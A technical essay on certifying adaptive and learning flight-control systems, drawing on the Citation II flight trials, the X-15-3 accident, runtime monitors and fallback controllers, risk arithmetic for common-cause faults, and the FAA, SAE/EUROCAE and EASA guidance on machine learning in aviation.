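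From the third trial of August 2023, the controller learned continuously, and only two of the remaining 26 trials failed. Both failures came when the pilots extended the flaps to 40 degrees while the controller was learning. It had passed when the pilots set the flaps to 40 degrees beforehand, although its tracking oscillated slightly. It had also passed when they moved the flaps to 15 degrees and back during a trial. The failures therefore seem to have been caused more by the size of the change during learning than by the final flap setting. A control surface failure during learning would also be a large change.

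These results are encouraging for a controller that had no model at the start of each trial, but the standard for passing was loose. The reports plot the tracking but give no error figures, and some oscillatory responses counted as successes. The tests left out four of the 15 design specifications: disturbance rejection, the speed and precision of the response, handling qualities, and tolerance of an engine failure. The flaps and landing gear changed the aircraft's behaviour in ways engineers already understood, so the tests do not show how the controller would respond to unforeseen damage.

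### The loss of X-15-3

Controllers that adjust themselves in flight go back to the 1960s and the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. The third X-15 had a Honeywell system, the MH-96, that adjusted its own feedback gains. On 15 November 1967, on its 65th flight, the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. After 64 flights without a loss, the loss rate could still have been nearly 5 percent per flight.

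The X-15 needed very different gains during a single flight because its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of its path and a strong effect lower down. The MH-96 raised each gain until the control loop started to oscillate slightly at a characteristic frequency, then held the gain near that point. In the earlier example with a delay of three samples, such a system would settle near g = 0.45.

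The method assumes that a gain that is too high always causes an oscillation the system can detect, and that the system can reduce the gain in time. A limit on the actuator's speed can break both assumptions. If a surface moves at no more than 25 degrees per second, a full cycle takes at least about 0.3 seconds when it swings 2 degrees either side of centre, and at least 1.6 seconds when it swings 10 degrees either side. The oscillation therefore slows as it grows, and a detector tuned to the faster frequency may respond less as the danger increases.

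During the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the control system and distracted Adams. The aircraft drifted off heading near the top of its path, at about 266,000 feet, and entered a spin at roughly Mach 5 on the way down. It came out of the spin in an inverted dive. The MH-96 then went into a sustained pitch oscillation and failed to reduce its gain as the air grew denser. Loads exceeded 15 g before the aircraft broke up.

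The joint NASA and Air Force accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument display and possibly vertigo, and the subsequent break-up to the adaptive system. The order of events supports separating the two, because the pitch oscillation began after the spin and so can't have caused it. It is less clear whether another controller would have saved the aircraft. A fixed gain low enough for dense air might have avoided the oscillation, but Adams would still have had to recover from a steep, inverted dive at more than four times the speed of sound.

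### Comparing the cases

| Case | What it adjusts | Main data hypothesis | Check during operation | Failures injected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation X, simulation | Linear model and network | Informative data, bounded disturbances | Large prediction errors reset part of the estimator | Half the elevator's effectiveness lost | Level 1 in all 64 conditions |
| F-15, 2003 | Corrections to 13 derivatives | Enough excitation | Tests on every estimate | None, but the pre-trained model was wrong | Found the largest error, output only recorded |
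| F-15, 2006 | Network weights | Bounded model error | Dead zones and weight limits, which restrict learning but do not test the hypothesis | Reduced stability, frozen stabilator | Better stability margins, little or no help with the stabilator |
| GTMax helicopter | Network weights | Informative stored data | Each new sample must differ from the last | None | Modest improvement in tracking |
| Citation II | Linear model and control rule | Continual excitation, no large sudden change | Engineers watched the data live | None, but flaps and gear moved | 29 of 36 trials met the specifications |
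| X-15-3 | Feedback gains | Excess gain causes a recognisable oscillation | None | None, but an electrical disturbance occurred | Aircraft lost |

In the two 2026 studies, Pan and colleagues' quadrotor retrained its network in flight, while Hirano and Tsukamoto's flapping-wing drone flew with a frozen network, as the F-15 did in 1999.

Flights with a frozen network all test the same weights, but a learning controller may start each flight with different ones. The Citation II engineers avoided this by resetting the parameters after each trial. This makes their 36 trials easier to compare, but the trials provide no evidence about a controller that keeps what it has learned from one flight to the next.

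## Combining the claims in a certification argument

A safety argument for a learning controller has to cover every hour of flight, including hours when the learning data violate a theorem's hypothesis. While the hypothesis holds, the data-dependent claim shows that the aircraft follows its commands closely. When the hypothesis fails, a runtime monitor should raise an alarm and switch to a fallback controller. If the monitor reacts late or not at all, input-independent limits on the weights and commands restrict the harm the learner can do.

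These parts support each other only if something guarantees what each of them assumes. The fallback controller for the unstable aircraft in the section on monitoring could recover only from deviations below 10 degrees. The output limit and an early enough alarm together guaranteed that the deviation was still below 10 degrees when the fallback controller took over. The monitor's assumption is harder to meet, because a noise monitor needs informative data and the design provides them only if the controller adds deliberate movements. Engineers who wrote down only the conclusion of each proof or test could easily overlook this gap.

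### A record for each result

Sheldon and Mili proposed a format that makes such gaps visible, in a short paper for a workshop on verifying learning systems at the NIPS conference in Whistler, Canada, in December 2004. Engineers record five things about each result: the goal (the property they tried to show, such as correctness), the reference (the specification they showed it against), the assumption, the certainty and the method. The first four fit into one formula:

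P(S ≥ R | A) = p

Here S is the system, R the reference, A the assumption and p the certainty, while the sign ≥ stands for the goal. For an imaginary learning controller, the records might look like this, with correctness as the goal in every row:

| Part | Reference | Assumption | Certainty | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | The correction never exceeds 5 degrees | The computer executes the code correctly | 1 | Proof |
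| Learning controller | The tracking error stays within a bound | Bounded noise, informative data, a correct model of the aircraft | 1 | Proof |
| Monitor | An alarm follows every violation in time | Violations in service resemble those in the tests | 0.99 | Simulation |
| Fallback controller | The aircraft recovers after a handover | The aircraft is still recoverable, and its damage resembles the damage in the tests | 0.9999 | Simulation |

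Sheldon and Mili point out that each method relies on an assumption. A proof assumes that the real environment behaves as the formal model prescribes, and fault tolerance assumes that the error detection and recovery logic has no faults. The monitor and the fallback controller therefore need at least as much scrutiny as the learner.

Their rule for combining results multiplies two certainties that hold under the same assumption A. The four rows above have different assumptions, so engineers first have to bring them under a common one. For proofs, engineers can join the assumptions, because a proved claim stays proved when they add conditions to its hypothesis. Statistical results need new evidence for each combination, because added conditions can change their certainty. For example, a monitor that catches 99 percent of all violations might catch none of those that come from a frozen sensor,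 so adding the assumption "the sensor has frozen" could reduce the certainty from 0.99 to 0.

The paper gives the multiplication rule as an illustration and leaves the other rules for later. It raises but doesn't answer the question of what a safety result from testing and a separate recoverability result together establish about an adaptive program.

### A risk calculation

Suppose that the hypothesis fails once in 1,000 flight hours, the monitor misses 1 violation in 100, and the limits fail to contain 1 miss in 100. The probability of losing the aircraft this way in any hour is

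10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷

The monitor detects the other 99 percent of violations and hands over to a fallback controller. If that controller fails once in 10,000 handovers, this adds

10⁻³ × 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, or 200 times the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Even when the limit "fails to contain" a miss, it still keeps the correction to at most 5 degrees. But in 1 miss out of 100, 5 degrees in the wrong direction is enough to lose the aircraft, for example because it is close to the ground. That rate depends on the aircraft and the situations it flies in, so a proof about the code cannot establish it.

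The total also leaves out losses that occur while the hypothesis holds. A tracking theorem depends on a model of the aircraft, and a statistical guarantee has its own error rate. If a modeling error or a failure of the statistical guarantee causes a loss once in ten million hours, the total rises by another 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The original calculation also omits false alarms. One false alarm in ten hours would be far better than the rates in the section on monitoring. But if the fallback controller fails once in 10,000 of these handovers, false alarms alone cause a loss rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, 50 times the total in the original calculation. The fallback controller should fail less often with an intact aircraft, but even one failure in a million handovers would add 10⁻⁷ an hour.

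A perfect monitor or a perfect fallback controller alone would not bring the original total down to the target, because missed violations and fallback failures each contribute 10⁻⁷. Making the hypothesis fail less often reduces both contributions, but if nothing else improved, the hypothesis could fail only once in 200,000 hours. The requirements look more reasonable if the hypothesis, the monitor and the fallback controller all improve. For example, if the hypothesis fails once in 20,000 hours, the monitor misses 1 violation in 1,000, the limits still fail in 1 miss out of 100 and the fallback controller fails once in a million handovers, the total is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

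By the 3/n rule, demonstrating each of these four figures at 95 percent confidence takes

- 60,000 flight hours without a violation,
- 3,000 injected violations without a miss,
- 300 violations with the monitor switched off and no loss of the aircraft, and
- 3 million handovers without a failure.

Only the flight hours require real flying, because they concern the data that real aircraft produce. A simulator can supply most of the other evidence, to the extent that it resembles the aircraft. The total work is large, but far less than the three billion failure-free flight hours that a direct demonstration would require. This saving depends on being allowed to multiply the figures.

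### When one fault defeats several protections

Multiplication is always correct if each probability takes the earlier events into account. Let V be a violation of the hypothesis, M a miss by the monitor and L the loss of the aircraft. Then

P(V and M and L) = P(V) × P(M | V) × P(L | V and M)

The 300 simulations with the monitor switched off measure P(L | V), the share of all violations that the limits fail to contain, rather than the last factor. The two are equal only if the limits contain missed violations as often as they contain others. If engineers know only that the monitor misses 1 percent of violations and the limits fail to contain 1 percent, these could be the same 1 percent. The loss rate from missed violations could then be as high as 10⁻⁵ an hour, a hundred times the product in the original example.

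One sensor fault can have this effect. Suppose an airspeed sensor frozen at its last value causes one violation in ten. Its readings are smooth and within their normal range, so a monitor that relies on the same sensor detects nothing. The monitor now misses almost 11 percent of violations.

The limits may depend on the sensor too. Five degrees of surface movement can be harmless at low speed and dangerous at high speed, so designers may let the permitted correction vary with airspeed. If the sensor freezes and the aircraft then accelerates, the software allows too large a correction. With the other figures unchanged, the loss rate depends on how much the frozen sensor affects:

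| Effect of the frozen sensor | Loss rate per hour | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| No special effect, all figures independent | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 200 |
| The monitor misses every such violation | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,200 |
| The monitor misses it and the limits never contain it | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |

In the last row, the loss rate is almost equal to the rate at which the sensor freezes, as if the protections did not exist. Improving the monitor's performance on other violations would not noticeably lower the loss rate.

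Engineers can easily overlook this in testing, however many violations they inject, if the violations don't have the same mix of causes as in service. If they inject 300 violations while all the simulated sensors work, they may correctly measure a miss rate of 1 percent for such violations. With the in-service mix, about 30 of the 300 would involve the frozen sensor, and the misses would be obvious.

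Sheldon and Mili's example of a safety property is that no single point of failure may cause the loss of the vehicle. The frozen sensor in the last row violates this requirement, however small the product of the separate figures is. A common cause can also affect people, as the electrical disturbance on the X-15-3 did.

Designers can reduce the dependence by giving the monitor and the fallback controller different sensors from the learner's. A fixed limit reduces it further because it needs no sensor. For example, a 5-degree limit on the correction holds even when the airspeed reading is wrong. A limit based on what is safe at the current airspeed may look like an ordinary limit, but it is a data-dependent claim that assumes the airspeed reading is correct.

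### How weak the hypothesis should be

A weak hypothesis is often easier to justify in such an argument. Engineers can often derive a bound on noise from the physics of a sensor and the range of its output, whereas to show that errors are independent with mean zero, they would need evidence about every pattern the errors could form. A weak hypothesis also fails less often. If it failed once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 1,000, the total in the original risk calculation would fall from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁹.

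The objection is that the bound may be too loose to be of any use. Suppose that an aircraft stalls at an angle of attack of 15 degrees and the controller may command up to 10, which leaves a margin of 5 degrees. Twenty times a second, the deviation from the commanded angle shrinks to 99 percent of its value, and a disturbance adds or subtracts at most 0.08 degrees. From this bound alone, the deviation can reach

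0.08 / (1 − 0.99) = 8 degrees

The claim that the deviation never exceeds 8 degrees is true, but it allows an angle of attack of 18 degrees, so it doesn't show that the aircraft avoids a stall.

The result changes greatly if the disturbances are also assumed to be independent with mean zero. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded quantities strays far from its mean, then gives a probability below 10⁻¹² that the deviation crosses the 5-degree margin in an hour, less than a thousandth of the target.

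The strong hypothesis gives this result by excluding the dangerous case, a gust that pushes at full strength in one direction for 98 samples, or about five seconds, and uses up the whole margin. Assuming independence makes such a gust almost impossible, but a real gust usually lasts much longer than the twentieth of a second between samples, so consecutive disturbances push the same way. The figure of 10⁻¹² is therefore of very little use for flight in turbulence.

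A bound wider than the safe envelope also makes the monitor less useful. The gust of 98 samples satisfies the weak hypothesis, so a monitor that checks only this hypothesis raises no alarm while the aircraft stalls. Because losses can occur without any violation, a low failure rate for the hypothesis no longer implies a low loss rate.

Whether to strengthen the hypothesis depends on why the bound is loose. Clavière and colleagues explain that analyses which over-approximate a system's behaviour are sound but incomplete, so a safe system may fail them. Another technique, falsification, searches for an actual trajectory that breaks the safety property, so it can prove that a system is unsafe but never that it is safe.

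Using both methods helps to find out why a claim has not been proved. If falsification finds a data sequence within the hypothesis that stalls the aircraft, as the gust does here, the claim is false and no calculation can prove it. If a long search finds nothing, a sharper calculation may be enough. Ng and Kim's bound is probably an example of the second case, because it has a factor of more than 10^74 while the simulated state stayed small.

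One remedy for the stalling aircraft is to command a smaller angle of attack. If the command is limited to 7 degrees, the worst case is 15 degrees and the weak hypothesis is just sufficient. But lift is roughly proportional to the angle of attack at a given speed, so the aircraft has to fly about 20 percent faster to carry the same weight. That may be unacceptable for a damaged aircraft heading for a short runway.

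Engineers can also look for a hypothesis of intermediate strength. Suppose the disturbance stays within 0.02 degrees per sample outside gusts and 0.08 during them, and that gusts last at most two seconds and come at least ten seconds apart. The deviation then stays below 4.2 degrees, which is within the margin, and this bound requires no assumption about probabilities. The hypothesis allows steady sensor offsets and gusts that push in the worst direction. Meteorological records could support the hypothesis, and software with a good estimate of the disturbance could check in flight that it holds. The best hypothesis for a certification argument is therefore usually the weakest one whose bound fits inside the safe envelope.

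### What DO-178C can cover

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in the national airspace when Konatala and colleagues reported on their Citation II flights in 2024. The reasons they list include undefined specifications, the difficulty of proving stability, too few detailed simulations with nonlinear effects, and a lack of effective monitoring tools.

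Jacklin and colleagues found no explicit guidance on adaptive systems in DO-178B. Its successor DO-178C, published in 2011, still requires engineers to show that software behaves exactly as its requirements prescribe. Clavière and colleagues see two obstacles to showing this for neural networks. The only specification is usually a set of examples, which doesn't cover the inputs between them. Even with a complete specification, training doesn't guarantee that the network meets it, so a proof of exact correctness may fail because the network is not exactly correct.

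A learning controller contains a lot of ordinary software. The update rule, the projection, the rate limit and the check for NaN have exact requirements that engineers can trace to lines of code. Konatala and colleagues chose their software tools partly because the tools can generate C code that complies with standards such as DO-178C. Such compliance would show that the aircraft runs the intended learning rule, but not that the rule produces good weights from a particular flight's data. Input-independent claims therefore fit the existing standard much better than data-dependent ones.

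### Learned and learning systems in the FAA's roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed during operation, from "learning" AI, which changes. For learned AI, the FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate, since they require any system to perform its intended function and limit the effects of its failures. It considers the detailed guidance on software and hardware inadequate, because engineers can't trace thousands of network weights to higher-level requirements.

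The roadmap treats safety assurance for learning AI as a research topic. A controller that updates its weights 40 times a second goes through 144,000 versions an hour, so nobody can qualify each version separately, and the assurance has to address the learning itself. The FAA's first option is to build the assurance into the operating environment, which resembles a runtime monitor with a fallback controller. The second is to make it part of the learning process, which resembles projection and Ng and Kim's test of every new gain. The roadmap adds that learning systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

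The FAA wants to gain experience with low-risk uses before it moves on to critical ones. It suggests starting with experimental aircraft, small uncrewed aircraft and functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Limits that hold for any input could help a learning controller qualify as a low-risk use. If its correction can't exceed 1 degree, and engineers show that a 1-degree correction in the wrong direction never has more than a minor effect, its failures will have only minor effects whatever it learns. But a controller limited to 1 degree could do little to help an aircraft that has lost an aileron.

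### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a common standard for machine learning in aviation, which will appear as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the scope of the seventh draft, which explicitly excludes learning in flight. The first issue covers only supervised learning that takes place offline, before the system enters service. A deployed model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

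The draft also limits how critical the function may be. Each item has a design assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. The levels run from A, for items whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for items whose failure would not affect safety. The first issue covers nothing above level C, which corresponds to major failures. A flight controller whose errors could cause a crash would normally need level A, so even a frozen network in that role would probably be out of scope.

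Designers might argue for a lower level for the learning controller if an independent fallback controller, developed to level A, could always prevent the crash. That argument fails if a single sensor fault can disable both controllers. Even if the argument holds, learning in flight would still be excluded.

The committee has repeatedly needed more time. The first ballot received about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, publication was planned for June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Until then, the joint committee has no guidance for a controller like the one on the Citation II, even if the controller does not learn in flight.

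### EASA's guidance and rulemaking

In an overview for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI by its relationship with the human user. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI cooperates with them under human oversight, and Level 3 AI is advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. An inner-loop controller that acts many times a second under a pilot's general supervision doesn't clearly fit any of these levels, because no pilot can review its individual commands.

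In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to individual fields of aviation. Under EASA's terms of reference, this work is expected to lead to changes in all related certification specifications, so it could eventually affect the rules for flight controls.

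EASA's guidance has developed faster than its rules. In June 2026, the agency released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Konatala and colleagues had criticised the earlier guidance for leaving out more autonomous systems, and the draft begins to fill that gap.

Guidance on reinforcement learning does not amount to permission to learn in flight, because engineers can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, freeze its weights and then certify it like any other learned system. EASA's overview contains no procedure for approving a model that changes during flight, but it doesn't expressly forbid one either. It does call for configuration control, which means keeping track of which version is in service. This is straightforward for a frozen network, but the term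 would need a new interpretation if the network kept changing in flight.

### Operating conditions and evidence about data

The FAA and EASA both want developers to state the conditions in which a system will operate. The FAA expects developers of learned systems to consider the range of operating conditions over the product's life as part of the initial assurance. If conditions later depart from that range, the aircraft's continued-safety programme must address the change. EASA asks for evidence that a system works within its "declared operational domain". Applicants should define the domain's limits, state what the system must not do, and show how it performs in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions.

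For a frozen network, ranges of speed, altitude and sensor values can define the domain. A learning controller can go wrong even when every value is in range, as the small learner did when its commands faded. A learning controller's declared domain would therefore also have to specify how quickly conditions may change, how long a disturbance may last and how much excitation the controller needs.

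Damage is even harder to specify, because engineers have to state what an operational domain includes. They could describe damage by its effects instead of its causes, for example as any loss of up to 80 percent of one surface's effectiveness. This would cover both a jammed hinge pin and a bird strike if the effects are the same. It would still exclude a surface that acts in reverse, so the argument has to rely on the fallback controller for that case.

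Translating the domain of a whole aircraft system into conditions for its network is also an unsolved problem for frozen networks. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on this step and on tracing the assumptions from one level to the next.

EASA expects developers to control how they collect, select and label data, and to show that the data are of good quality and represent the operational domain. Before the flight, nobody can select or label a learning controller's data, but engineers can examine evidence for the hypothesis, such as sensor failure histories, noise measurements and records of how much excitation ordinary flights provide. For the stalling aircraft, they would need to know how long gusts last and how soon one follows another.

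EASA also asks how operators will detect changes in the data after a system enters service. A log of the monitor's alarms could help. If a fleet recorded 30 real violations in 10,000 hours, the assumed rate of one in 1,000 would be too low by a factor of three, and the total in the original risk calculation would rise from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. But the log contains only violations the monitor detects, so the frozen airspeed sensor would never appear in it.
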